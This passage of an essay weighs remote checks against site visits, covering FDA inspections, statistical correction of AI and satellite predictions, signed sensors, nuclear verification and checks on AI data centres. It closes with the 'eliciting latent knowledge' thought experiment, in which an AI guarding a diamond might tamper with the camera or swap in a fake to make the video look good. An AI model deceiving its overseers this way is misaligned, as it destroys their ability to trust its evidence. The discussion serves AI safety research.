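Advance notice also matters when inspections are done in person. Makofske's earlier research studied Las Vegas buildings with several food outlets, where inspectors often check many in one trip. The same outlet did worse when the inspector reached it first than when it came later and the staff had probably heard about the inspections. Violations that staff could fix quickly drove the difference. In Los Angeles County, inspectors similarly found more violations at an outlet on days when they inspected no others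 in the building.

People can also adapt to an instrument's schedule. Some American air-pollution monitors run only every sixth day, on a known schedule. According to Makofske's summary of a study by Zou, satellites recorded 1.6% less pollution near these monitors on monitoring days than on other days. When officials retired some of the monitors, pollution rose on what would have been monitoring days and changed little on the others. The on-site monitors gave a misleading picture, and satellite data revealed this. Field experiments on auditing and corruption test this kind of adaptation more directly.

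So an announced visit solves only part of the problem. The visitor can choose where to look and can touch things, but the people at the site can still change its condition beforehand. How much this matters depends on the claim. A homeowner with a week's notice can't add a bedroom, but can easily paint over a damp patch.

### Drug factories and the firm's camera

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories around the world that make drugs for the American market. The pandemic stopped most of its travel and gave it an obvious reason to try video. But it carried out only nine live video evaluations of drug factories in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, according to *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

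FDA officials told GAO that investigators can't be sure they are getting a complete view of a factory, because the factory controls the video. Thick walls and machinery also interfered with the Wi-Fi, and calls to Asia took place in the middle of the night in the United States.

The FDA also can't force a firm to take part in a remote evaluation. It can take regulatory action if a factory refuses to let a visiting investigator photograph a machine, but not if the factory refuses to show the same machine on a video tour. The firms in all nine evaluations had a reason to cooperate because their products were awaiting approval, a licence or emergency authorisation. A factory with something to hide and no application pending could refuse.

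GAO interviewed ten current and former investigators, and all of them preferred visits to remote inspections except in limited circumstances, such as when a new drug application names a factory with a good record. Ten people are too few to represent the whole workforce, and inspectors might be expected to defend in-person inspections. But heavy travel is one of the main reasons FDA investigators quit, so they also had a personal reason to prefer video.

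Officials added that a remote assessment takes an investigator about as long as a visit, apart from the travel, and that they would rather spend the time at the factory. That weakens the economic case for video, although travel is a large cost. GAO found that the FDA carried out 36% fewer drug inspections in fiscal year 2023 than in 2019, partly because it was short of investigators.

This testimony is useful, especially about the camera, but it doesn't measure what the video tours missed, and nine tours would be too few to do so. The Maricopa figures are much stronger evidence on that point, even though a hospital kitchen is very different from a drug factory.

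Cuddy and colleagues found in *Health Affairs* that compliance was worse at drug factories that had gone longer without an inspection, according to *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023). In 2019, 14% of domestic inspections and 9% of foreign ones ended with the FDA's worst classification, and by 2021 both shares had doubled. The doubling is poor evidence of how much quality fell, because some of it probably reflects which factories the agency chose to visit. Those it inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely to have a history of problems as those it didn't.

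### Where a request for records was enough

The FDA had much more success with records requests. It sent more than 500 to find out whether factories it had never inspected for this purpose needed an inspection. More than 200 requests led it to take the factory off its inspection list, for instance because the factory wasn't making drugs for the American market. Without the requests, investigators might have made a long trip to each of those factories.

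The agency also used records to respond to emergencies. After tests found toxic methanol in some hand sanitisers, it sent about 700 requests to manufacturers, asking whether they were doing the required contamination tests. It sent about 170 more to makers of liquid medicines after contaminated products were linked to over 300 deaths abroad, mostly of young children. Some firms ignored the requests or gave inadequate answers, and the FDA sent warning letters and put manufacturers on a list that lets officials detain their products at the border. GAO reports that this helped the agency keep potentially contaminated drugs out of the country without inspecting the manufacturers.

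These successes depended a good deal on the question being asked. A factory's records can usually show whether it makes drugs for American customers. It is harder to tell from them whether the factory tests each batch, because a firm can write down a test it never ran. But if a firm can't produce any test results, the FDA already knows most of what it needs to know.

Records requests are also compulsory, unlike video tours. *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the FDA sent warning letters to two Chinese makers of drug ingredients for refusing such requests. A remote reviewer can learn something from a refusal if the other party was required to answer.

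All six industry groups that GAO interviewed thought records reviews would go faster with a phone call or video meeting to discuss the records. But investigators were reluctant to suggest this because, according to FDA officials, a live discussion would turn a compulsory request into a voluntary evaluation, which the firm could decline. In its budget requests for fiscal years 2023 to 2025, FDA asked for the power to require live evaluations.

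The FDA also relies on inspections by European regulators, and used almost 200 of their reports in place of its own inspections in fiscal year 2023. FDA staff review these reports at their desks, but someone independent of the factory has still visited it. The quality of the reports varies with the inspector. One regulator, from a country without a formal recognition agreement, sent a three-page report with too little detail for the agency to use.

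### The FDA's rules since 2025

The FDA has since made remote tools a permanent part of its work, while keeping site visits for the cases where it most expects problems. Its guidance *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (June 2025) covers voluntary and mandatory assessments, including requests for records before an inspection or in place of one.

*FDA finalizes guidance on alternative inspection tools* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that further guidance in September 2025 allows remote tools to replace visits to factories named in pending drug applications. The guidance doesn't apply to routine surveillance, follow-up inspections or inspections prompted by a specific concern. This is sensible, because an applicant who wants the FDA's approval has more reason to be helpful than a firm under suspicion, which may be selective about what it shows on camera.

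The September guidance also covers experts who join a site inspection by video. A firm that declines to host a video session may wait longer for a decision, and the FDA may bring its own equipment. The agency says it doesn't intend to record these sessions. An industry association had argued that recordings could expose trade secrets and might break privacy rules in some countries. Those are fair concerns, but without a recording, nobody can check later what the expert saw.

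The FDA has moved towards unannounced inspections of foreign factories. These factories used to get up to 12 weeks' notice, and most unannounced inspections took place in the United States, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). An earlier pilot tried unannounced inspections in India and China. NSF's *US FDA* (2025) reports that by May 2024, 94 of the pilot's 114 inspections in India and 16 of its 28 in China were unannounced.

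In May 2025 the FDA said it would extend unannounced inspections to more foreign factories. It also planned to clarify that investigators should refuse hotels and taxis arranged by the firms they inspect, which makes sense because a driver who works for the factory knows when the inspector is coming.

The agency noted that it found serious deficiencies abroad more than twice as often as at home, even though foreign firms had time to prepare for inspections. The foreign factories may have been worse, so this comparison doesn't show the effect of advance notice. But if notice leads inspectors to find fewer problems in drug factories, as it did in Maricopa's kitchens, the true gap was even wider.

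*Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, by senior FDA officials Miller and Zeta, reports a sharp rise in the share of foreign inspections that were unannounced. Between fiscal year 2025 and August 2026, it rose from 47% to 87% for the FDA's India office and from 19% to 61% for its China office. But the India office's total fell from 139 inspections to 76, with part of the second year still to run, and the number of unannounced ones barely changed, from about 65 to about 66. Nearly all the change in India's percentage came from making fewer announced visits. In China, the number of unannounced inspections roughly doubled, from about 36 to about 70.

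Surprise visits can waste inspectors' time. Early in the pandemic, Maricopa's inspectors kept turning up at restaurants that had temporarily closed, apparently because phoning ahead would have revealed the visit. Surprise visits also depend on support staff. RAPS reported that the FDA paused its pilot of surprise inspections abroad after the layoffs of April 2025, which removed many of the staff who arranged travel.

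### Remote checks without an appointment

If advance notice accounts for much of what remote inspections miss, a reviewer could keep using video but stop scheduling the calls. For example, an inspector could call a kitchen at a random time, ask whoever answers to walk straight to the refrigerator, and choose which shelf and container to see. Because these calls require no travel, an agency could call more places, or call the same places more often.

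This should catch a lot of warm food. It would probably also help with the slip in standards, because kitchens would again have to be ready at any time. But staff could let the phone ring while they tidied up, so the reviewer would need the power to treat a long delay as a failure, which the FDA lacks for its video tours. Staff would also still choose where to point the phone. A tamper-evident camera may prove that nobody altered the footage, but it can't show what was behind the person filming.

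The aerial photographs of the 10,000 roofs are much harder to stage than a roofer's own pictures would be, because homeowners don't control the aircraft and rarely know when it is coming. The aerial photographs still can't show what is under the oak.

Reviewers can also take part remotely without leaving the factory in control of the camera. In a pilot run by several drug regulators, one country's inspector goes to the factory and colleagues in other countries join by video. The FDA had taken part in two of these inspections by May 2024, once at the factory and once remotely. The remote regulators still can't smell or touch anything, but the inspector at the factory can do it for them. This way, one visit could serve several reviewers.

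For buildings, a different argument for video is that the alternative may be no inspection at all. *How Virtual Construction Inspections Can Address California's Housing Crisis* (2026), by the Californian urban policy group SPUR, gives an example of a home repair with $1,200 in administrative and waiting costs, including $800 for a plumber to stand by during a four-hour window. A remote inspection would avoid much of that. SPUR found that fewer than 20% of water heater replacements had a permit in most of the places it looked at, and it sees costly and cumbersome permitting as a cause.

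This argument is strong for simple jobs. If video inspections catch only half the faults but lead many more people to apply for permits, they may well find more bad water heaters than visits that most homeowners avoid. That depends on how many more people would apply, since homeowners may also skip permits because of the fee or because they doubt the work would pass.

Building departments already allow remote inspection for some checks but not others. Florida lets them inspect virtually, except for certain structural inspections, according to Building Design+Construction. Maricopa County's *Virtual, Video and Photo* describes a service that accepts photographs or video when a builder asks for a re-inspection. An inspector has usually visited the site by then and knows which defect to look for, so the photograph only has to show whether the builder fixed it, although the builder could still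 send a picture of something else, such as a different pipe.

A county could measure how much distance matters by randomly assigning kitchens to video calls or visits, either scheduled or unannounced. This would supply the combinations missing from the Maricopa comparison. To find out what the calls missed, the county would also have to send an inspector, unannounced, to some of the kitchens that had just passed on video.

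## The case that a random sample of visits is enough, and what satellite maps show

Surprise visits to a small random sample of Maricopa's video-inspected kitchens would show roughly how much those inspections had missed across the county. People who hold the third view would check AI systems the same way, by measuring a system's error at a few hundred randomly chosen sites and correcting its overall figure by that amount.

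On this view, the model doesn't need to be right, because the visits measure its error whatever the cause, even if it misses everything under a tree or errs for reasons nobody understands. At the usual pace after a storm, one field team would need 100 to 500 days to visit all 10,000 of the insurer's roofs, but 4 to 20 days to visit a sample of 400.

But the visited sites must form a *probability sample*, which means that they are chosen at random and that every site has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The chances don't have to be equal.

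Satellite mapping is the best test of whether a random sample of visits is enough. Its models label millions of places that almost nobody visits, and researchers have been correcting the labels with ground samples since the 1980s.

### How far maps depart from the ground

In *What Can Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning Measure?*, Proctor, Carleton and colleagues (2025) ran 115 large experiments to see what a general-purpose method could predict from a high-resolution image of the Earth. On average, the predictions explained roughly half the variation in ground measurements. Social conditions were about as easy to predict as natural ones. For example, the predictions explained 55% of the variation in both female literacy and bird diversity.

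When a model accounts for half the variation, its typical error is still about 71% (the square root of one half) as large as the error from ignoring the images and guessing the overall average for every place. This is good enough to sketch which regions are worse off, but not to support a claim about one village. Some things are much easier to see from above than others. In the American data that Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024) used in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in forest cover, but only 52% for road length.

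Even a map that is right about most places can give a badly wrong total. Lu and colleagues showed this with a crop map of Iowa. They treated the map as the truth, with maize at 35% of the points. A deliberately corrupted copy still matched the original at 86% of the points, but counting its maize points gave 21%. Every error labelled a maize point as something else, so none cancelled out.

Errors also matter when people use a map to study how one thing varies with another, such as how quickly forest thins out with elevation. Proctor, Carleton and Sum (2026), in *Parameter recovery using remotely sensed variables*, examined this using satellite-based predictions and more direct measurements of six variables, including income, population density and road length, for 40,000 one-kilometre squares across the continental United States. For 40 pairs of related variables, they estimated the strength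 of each relationship twice, once from the direct measurements alone and once with satellite predictions replacing the measurements of one variable.

A 95% confidence interval is a range that should miss the right answer only about one time in twenty, but the intervals from the satellite predictions missed it more than three-quarters of the time. They were narrow because the predictions covered so many squares, but they were often centered on the wrong number.

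The satellite versions got the direction of the relationship right 99% of the time, but they got its strength wrong. The median error was 23% when the predictions served as the explanatory variable and 10% when they served as the outcome. For a few pairs, the error was over 100%. So an uncorrected map can usually show whether richer areas are brighter at night, but it can't reliably show how much brighter they are.

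### Why the errors don't cancel out

Proctor and colleagues found two patterns in model errors that keep them from mostly averaging out over thousands of sites, as random noise would.

Predictions tend to fall too close to the average. When an image is ambiguous, a model trained to keep its errors small will predict a value near the average, so its predictions are too low for rich places and too high for poor ones. For income, the predictions preserved only 47% of the real differences, so a square with an income $10,000 above the average would typically get a prediction about $4,700 above it. For forest cover, which is easier to see, they preserved 90%.

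The second pattern was more harmful. A model's errors in one variable are often correlated with the level of another. Proctor and colleagues give the example of a model trained on images with few rural roads in dense forest. It would predict too little forest beside every road, so anyone who used the map to study roads would conclude that they destroy more forest than they do. More images of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model would make the same mistake beside each new road. For the insurer, damage hidden under trees would make leafy neighbourhoods look less damaged than they are.

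These errors can change conclusions about a policy. An American programme to cut nitrogen oxide emissions lowered fine-particle pollution by 1.03 micrograms per cubic metre, as measured by ground monitors. When Proctor and colleagues repeated the analysis with satellite-based estimates, the effect was about half as large. In Brazil, satellite data made stricter enforcement look more effective than it was. The government's system couldn't detect clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares, and people in municipalities under stricter enforcement made more of these small clearings. Using a finer map reduced the estimated effect by more than 20%.

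Gordon, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Estimates of Global Forest Cover Loss*, found similar patterns when they checked one of the most widely used maps of deforestation at 2,000 points in Africa. The map was more likely to miss clearing in rainy places, near cities, and where the surrounding land had also lost its trees, so it understated deforestation most where the most forest had been cleared.

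### Measuring the error and adding it back

The correction itself is simple. Suppose an AI system has produced an output, *f*, for each of *N* sites, and inspectors have found the true value, *Y*, at *n* of them, with every site equally likely to get a visit. For the roofs, *f* is 1 if the system flagged the roof and 0 if it passed it, while *Y* is 1 if the inspector found damage and 0 if not. The insurer wants the mean of *Y* over all the roofs, which is the share with damage. By ordinary arithmetic:

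mean of *Y* over all *N* sites = mean of *f* over all *N* sites + mean of (*Y* − *f*) over all *N* sites

The insurer knows the first term on the right exactly, because the system has graded every roof. It doesn't know the second term, which is the system's average error, but it can estimate that from the visits:

estimate = mean of *f* over all *N* sites + mean of (*Y* − *f*) over the *n* visited sites

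A random sample of roofs will sometimes contain too many errors and sometimes too few, but the average over all possible samples matches the true error exactly. The estimate is therefore unbiased, regardless of how the model works or how good it is. If the system passed every roof without looking at any photographs, *f* would be 0 everywhere and the estimate would be the share of visited roofs with damage, as in an ordinary survey.

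A good model helps by narrowing the interval. When *N* is much larger than *n*, the standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically strays from the truth, is roughly:

standard error = √(variance of (*Y* − *f*) ÷ *n*)

The uncertainty here depends on how much the model's errors vary from site to site, and a good model's errors vary much less than the sites themselves do. If the model is right about nearly every roof, *Y* − *f* is nearly always 0, and it makes little difference which roofs the inspectors happen to visit. A model that overstates everything by the same amount does no harm either, because the correction removes a constant error completely.

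The formula does not include *N*, so 400 visits would give about the same precision for ten million roofs as for 10,000 if the errors were equally varied. This may be the best argument for the third view, because the number of visits needed hardly grows as AI systems take on more sites.

### Four hundred roofs

The insurer's system flagged 800 of its 10,000 roofs, or 8%. Suppose the insurer now picks 400 roofs at random from all 10,000 and sends inspectors to every one of them, with these results:

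| | Damaged | Sound | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by the system | 28 | 4 | 32 |
| Passed by the system | 20 | 348 | 368 |
| Total | 48 | 352 | 400 |

Each of the 20 missed faults counts as +1, each of the 4 false alarms counts as −1, and the other 376 roofs count as 0. The average error is 16 ÷ 400, or 4%. Adding this to 8% gives an estimate of 12%, so about 1,200 roofs have damage rather than 800.

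The variance of the errors is the average squared error, 24 ÷ 400 = 0.06, minus the square of the average error, 0.04² = 0.0016, which comes to 0.0584. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 9.6% to 14.4%.

An insurer that ignored the AI system and used only the visits would also estimate 12% (48 ÷ 400), but with a wider interval, 8.8% to 15.2%. It would need about 720 visits to match the precision of the combined method, so the model saved the insurer about 320 visits even though it missed 20 of the 48 damaged roofs in the sample.

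The two estimates agree only because 8% of the sampled roofs happened to be flagged, the same share as in the whole portfolio. Suppose chance had put 40 flagged roofs in the sample, and the system had made errors at about the same rate. The inspectors would have found about 55 damaged roofs, and the visits alone would have given an estimate of 13.75%. But the insurer knows that only 8% of all its roofs are flagged, so the formula corrects for the extra flagged roofs in the sample and gives 11.75%.

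A bad enough model can widen the interval. If the system tossed a coin for each roof, the estimate would still be unbiased, but the interval would run from about 6% to 18%. The insurer can correct for this by multiplying the model's outputs, wherever they appear in the formula, by a number calculated from the sample, usually between 0 and 1. For a useless model the number is close to 0, which brings the calculation back to the ordinary survey. For the roofs it is about 0.8, which narrows the interval very slightly, to 9.7–14.3%.

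### An old method with a new name

Machine-learning researchers call this method *prediction-powered inference*, after the 2023 paper of that name by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. The paper calls the correction the "rectifier" and extends the method from averages to quantities such as medians and regression coefficients.

For an average, though, the formula is much older. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that it is identical to one survey statisticians published in 1976, and that the version with the multiplier matches another standard survey method. This should reassure a cautious reviewer, because the guarantee comes from established sampling theory and doesn't depend on any claim about modern AI. Official statisticians have traditionally relied on probability samples for much the same reason. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production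 with Machine Learning* (2025) explains that estimates based on a statistical model are often more accurate but may be invalid if the model is wrong.

Mapmakers reached almost the same result with another method, called post-stratification. They sort the visited sites by their label on the map, work out how often each label is right, and apply those rates to the whole map. Of the 32 flagged roofs in the sample, 87.5% were damaged, and of the 368 passed roofs, 5.4% were. Applied to all 10,000 roofs, these rates give about 700 damaged roofs among the 800 flagged and about 500 among the 9,200 passed. Together, that is again 12% of all roofs, with an interval of 9.7–14.3%. Lu and colleagues prove that the two methods produce similar intervals for problems like this. Post-stratification is probably better for a report to managers, because it shows missed faults separately from false alarms.

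### What a map is worth in visits

Lu and colleagues tried prediction-powered inference on four real relationships and measured the benefit as a gain in effective sample size. A gain of 2 means that without the map they would have needed twice as many ground-truth points for an equally narrow interval.

| Relationship | Ground-truth points | Examples of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon deforestation with roads, rivers and terrain | 1,386 | 1.2 for distance from rivers, 1.4 for elevation |
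| US tree cover with aridity and terrain | 983 | 6.5 for aridity |
| US house prices with income, night lights and roads | 500 | 16.7 for income, 1.6 for road length |
| US forest cover with elevation and population | 500 | 6.6 for elevation |

The correction was necessary. In the last two cases, where Lu and colleagues could calculate the true answers, the uncorrected maps were off by as much as 64%. Every corrected interval contained the true answer, while only one of the intervals from the maps alone did.

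The gain of almost 17-fold is real but unusual. House prices and incomes were already available for all 46,418 squares, and only night lights and road length had to come from the model. Lu and colleagues therefore had most of what they needed to estimate the effect of income before they used any predictions. The gain for road length, which came from the model, was only 1.6-fold.

The gains were smaller for a simple total, which is closer to what the insurer wants. When Lu and colleagues estimated how much of the Brazilian Amazon had lost its forest between 2000 and 2015, using the map was equivalent to having 1.8 times as many ground-truth points. In the Iowa simulation, a map that was 96% accurate was equivalent to having nearly six times as many points, and one that was 73% accurate only 1.2 times as many. A reviewer with a mediocre model can expect to avoid some visits but not most of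 them.

Proctor and colleagues prefer a different correction, multiple imputation. They use the ground sample to learn how predictions relate to real values, fill in plausible real values everywhere else many times, and combine the results. This raised the share of intervals that contained the right answer from under 25% to over 90%. In their tests it usually did at least as well as prediction-powered inference, especially when satellite predictions stood in for the explanatory variable. But unlike the simple correction for an average, it requires a model of how the errors behave.

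### When the sample is merely convenient

All of this depends on choosing the sites at random. In practice, people go where it's easy. Field teams who label crops, for example, drive along roads, skip small plots and avoid steep ground.

Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the harm this does in *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*. They chose five European regions where farmers declare their crops for subsidies, so the right answer was known for every declared plot. They then simulated field teams with various habits and compared a crop model's score on the plots those teams would have labelled with its score across the whole region. The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed crops and false alarms.

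Favouring large plots inflated the score by 0.20 in Goriška, Slovenia. In Osnabrück, Germany, no sampling habit inflated it by more than about 0.03, and staying close to roads made little difference in any of the five regions. So a convenient sample is sometimes good enough, but the field team can't tell from its own labels whether it has a good one.

A partial fix is to estimate how likely each kind of plot was to be sampled and give more weight to the kinds that the team neglected. In one simulation in Vaucluse, France, where the team mostly labelled low-lying plots, the model scored 0.90 on those plots but 0.77 across the region. The weighted estimate was 0.78. Across the five regions, the largest average error was 0.07 with weighting and 0.18 with a common alternative, which tests the model on blocks of land that it didn't train on.

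Weighting works only if the skipped sites resemble the labelled ones that look similar in the data. If the insurer's inspectors skip every house with a locked gate, the insurer can give more weight to similar houses without gates, but the visits won't show whether the roofs behind the gates are worse.

In Kenya, where people had recorded crops with helmet-mounted cameras along roads, the model's score fell from 0.93 to 0.61 after weighting. There is no complete record of the region's crops to check the weighted score against, and the correction depended heavily on a few labels with very large weights. The drop is good evidence that 0.93 was too high, but much weaker evidence that the correct score is 0.61.

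Ground samples can be much less useful for correcting predictions in a different region. Proctor and colleagues divided the United States into a checkerboard and used ground samples from squares of one colour to correct predictions in the other. When the sample was spread evenly, 92% of the intervals for relationships with a satellite-based explanatory variable contained the right answer. When the squares were about 1,600 kilometres wide, the share fell nearly to 19%, the level without any correction.

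Even a random list of sites can become a convenience sample if people refuse visits. Suppose the owners of 40 of the 400 roofs turn the inspectors away. Depending on how many of those 40 roofs are damaged, the share of damaged roofs in the full sample could vary by 10 percentage points, about twice the width of the confidence interval. Owners who know their roof leaks may be the most likely to refuse. An insurer that wants the statistical guarantee of random sampling needs a right of access, or at least a rule that a refusal counts against the owner.

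Unequal chances of selection are much less of a problem, as long as somebody records them. Gordon and colleagues sampled more points where a preliminary model was unsure about deforestation, then weighted each point by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a point with a 1-in-100 chance counted as 100 points. They couldn't do this properly with an existing set of forest labels, because its creators hadn't recorded the chances and had dropped some of the points. Weighting like this may make the guarantee slightly weaker. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), which applies the method to opinion-style surveys with unequal weights, claims only that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows.

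### Right totals and wrong roofs

The 400 visits found 20 damaged roofs that the system had missed, which puts the total missed at about 500. The insurer can set aside money for the other 480, or decide that the system isn't good enough, but it can't send a roofer to any of them because it doesn't know where they are. The house under the oak had only a 4% chance of a visit. A rare enough fault may not turn up in the sample at all.

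The Amazon map was much more accurate about the total area deforested than about individual points. It detected 69% of the points that had lost their forest, and 71% of the points it marked as deforested really were. The misses and false alarms almost cancelled out, so the map's total was close to the corrected one. But anyone who used the map to prosecute individual landowners would have accused the wrong place about three times in ten. Nobody could have known that the total was sound until Lu and colleagues compared the map with ground truth.

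A correction that is right for the whole portfolio can be wrong for parts of it. Suppose a quarter of the roofs are under trees, and the system understates damage by 13 percentage points there but by only 1 point in the open. The overall correction is 4 points. If the insurer adds 4 points to both groups, it will still understate damage under the trees by 9 points and will overstate it in the open by 3. Mozer shows that more visits don't reduce this kind of error. The insurer has to calculate a separate correction for each group, and with only about 100 of the 400 visits under trees, the estimate for those roofs will be much less precise.

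### How long a correction lasts

A correction describes one model's errors on one set of sites at one time. If a hailstorm hits the city in June, the 4 points inspectors measured in April no longer apply, because the system may miss a different share of the new damage. The insurer has to draw a new sample. Proctor and colleagues didn't test ground data from other periods, but they suggest asking whether predictions and real conditions are still related in the same way.

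If the roofs haven't changed, an insurer that switches to a new model can run it on the same 400 roofs, compare its output with what the inspectors found, and calculate a new correction without paying for new visits. This works only if the developers kept those roofs out of the new model's training. Otherwise, as Lu and colleagues warn, its errors on them may look artificially small. Since AI developers release new models every few months, past inspections that are kept out of training data could be quite valuable.

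### When the ground truth is another picture

In much of this research, nobody visited the sites. Lu and colleagues got their 983 tree-cover points by estimating tree cover from high-resolution Google Maps images. In their forest-cover case, the "ground truth" was a satellite map from the same project whose deforestation data Gordon and colleagues found to be biased in Africa. Gordon and colleagues had two people examine sharper historical images of each point, and a member of the research team broke ties. They call the process imperfect, particularly for the early years, when sharp images were scarcer.

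This is reasonable for forests, since a person looking at a sharp photograph can usually tell whether the trees are still there. It is also much cheaper than an expedition to 2,000 places in Africa, and Lu and colleagues recommend it to people who have no field data. It can also reveal large errors. In research that Lu and colleagues cite, people who labelled high-resolution images found 40% to 47% more forest in the world's drylands than earlier satellite maps had shown.

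But a correction can only be as good as its values of *Y*. If visitors make mistakes in both directions, as the appraisers did when they measured houses, the mistakes mostly widen the interval. A fault that every observer misses is far more serious, and this is likely when observers rely on another photograph from above. If the insurer replaced its 400 visits with 400 careful readings of drone photographs, neither the analyst nor the AI system would see the damage under the oak. *Y* − *f* would be 0 for that roof, and the formula would count the AI system's answer as correct.

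## The case that secured sensors or the model's own knowledge can replace visits

An insurer that corrects its totals with 400 random visits needs a fresh sample after every big storm. People who hold the fourth view hope to avoid these visits. Some would make the evidence so hard to fake that a reviewer could rely on it from anywhere. Others would examine the AI system itself, on the theory that if it has produced misleading evidence, its calculations must contain some trace of this.

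Both ideas are mainly a defence against *tampering*, which means changing what a sensor or record shows without changing the condition it should measure.

### What signatures and seals prove

A signing camera contains a secret key, a long number that should never leave the device. When the camera takes a picture, it uses the key to compute a signature from the file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this device signed the file and that nobody has changed a pixel since. That would stop a roofer from retouching a photograph, or an AI agent from inventing one.

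But a signature doesn't show that the scene was genuine. A camera pointed at the neighbour's roof still produces a valid signature. A signed time and location could expose a roofer who sends a picture of last week's job, as long as the reviewer can trust the camera's clock and positioning signal. Anyone who copies the key out of the device can also sign whatever they like. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) cites the repeated vulnerabilities in Intel's SGX, a protected area inside a processor, as a sign of how hard it is to keep such secrets in practice.

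| Safeguard | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed image | Which device signed the file, and that nobody has altered it since | Whether the scene was genuine |
| Sealed camera | Whether anyone has opened the device | Whether anyone has rearranged what is in front of it |
| Several independent sensors | Whether different kinds of evidence agree | Any fault that all of them miss |

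Extra sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. A moisture sensor in the attic could detect the leak under the oak, while a second aerial camera would miss it for the same reason as the first. Using different kinds of sensor also makes cheating harder, because someone would have to fool each one in a different way and keep the results consistent.

Most seals are tamper-evident, meaning they don't keep anyone out but show afterwards that someone got in. Ansari argues that this is the right standard for hardware used to check on AI companies and governments, and that demanding a device nobody could break into is unrealistic. But a broken seal is useful only if someone finds out about it, which usually requires an inspector's visit. Some engineers have proposed a device that would destroy its own keys when anyone opened it, so a remote reviewer would stop receiving valid signatures.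 That would remove one reason for a visit, although Ansari reports that high physical security could take several years to achieve. The device also wouldn't help if someone left it alone and staged the scene.

### Nuclear safeguards still send inspectors

Nuclear arms control has the longest record of checking claims that a determined government might want to fake. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that under the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. International inspectors regularly check these declarations with surveillance equipment, but they also measure material on site and check that each facility's layout matches its description.

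Sealed cameras reduce the number of visits but don't eliminate them. A camera can watch a store all year, which an inspector can't do, but it can't show that the drums contained what the operator declared in the first place. An inspector has to measure the contents and seal the drums. Surveillance then lets reviewers rely on that measurement for longer.

According to Baker, the strongest version of each main type of nuclear verification system has had no known major failures. These systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations and detected all of them. That record is good, but it is limited evidence because it covers so few attempts and would omit any violations that remain secret.

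An earlier system for inspecting nuclear materials did worse because it concentrated on facilities that governments had declared. It repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite the inspections. Cameras and seals at declared sites could not have revealed the secret ones. Inspectors now also follow up tips from national intelligence agencies, which have satellites and spies. A reviewer of AI claims has the same problem if the AI leaves a site out of its report.

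The best nuclear example of replacing visits with sensors is the monitoring of weapons tests. It relies mainly on sensors, including an international network of 300 stations that detect the acoustic waves and airborne particles explosions produce. This works because a nuclear explosion sends signals far beyond the test site, to instruments that the testing country doesn't control. A lifted roof shingle produces no signal that distant instruments could detect. Even for nuclear tests, the comprehensive test ban treaty, which has not come into force, would allow on-site inspections to investigate suspicious events.

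### Checking what happens in a data centre

Researchers have proposed similar checks for international agreements on AI. If a government promised that nobody in its territory would train a model above a certain size without approval, other governments would need to check what thousands of chips in a distant building had been used for.

Some physical claims can be checked from a distance. Ansari describes a way to check roughly where a chip is by sending it a challenge that it needs its secret key to answer, then timing the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away. Someone trying to cheat can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. Few remote checks have such a solid basis. However, this one locates the key, so it reliably locates the chip only if nobody has copied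 the key.

Finding out what the chip is doing is much harder. Power consumption can reveal a large computing operation, but it can't by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Existing chips count their operations, but engineers designed these counters for debugging, and the chip's control software can access them.

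Ansari rated 20 such mechanisms by how close they are to working. Physical inspection of data centres is possible now. Secure meters inside the chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread enough.

Baker expects that even secure meters would need visits, so that inspectors could confirm that the verification hardware was present and that nobody had interfered with it. By his rough calculations, these inspections would cost about the same as, or less than, those that states already accept for nuclear material. One proposal combines sensors with sampling. Chips would save records of their training runs, and inspectors would examine the records from a sample of chips.

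Secured sensors can make visits less frequent, and an insurer could use them this way. An inspector could install a damp sensor in an attic, check that it works, seal it, and then return every few years instead of every year. That may be worthwhile for a factory or a data centre, but installing sensors in 10,000 ordinary houses would take 10,000 visits.

### A diamond and a camera

The other hope begins with a thought experiment published in December 2021 by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep powerful AI systems under control. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate or even follow, but the owner can watch the room through a camera. The system chooses what to do in three steps:

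1. **Predict.** For each possible plan, a model predicts what the camera will show.
2. **Judge.** The system estimates how good the predicted video would look to a person.
3. **Search.** The system tries many plans and carries out the one with the best-looking video.

A plan that stops the thief produces a video of a diamond on its pedestal, and so does a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or interferes with the camera. The owner can't tell these videos apart, and ranking plans by how their videos look doesn't separate them either. A system that searches through enough plans can therefore come across a deceptive one without intending to deceive anyone.

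Christiano and colleagues point out that the predictor must still have worked out what would happen, because it could hardly predict the camera's false image unless the deception affected its calculations. They call this information *latent knowledge*, and getting the model to report it truthfully is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. If the owner could ask whether the diamond is really there and get an honest answer, nobody would need to go and look.

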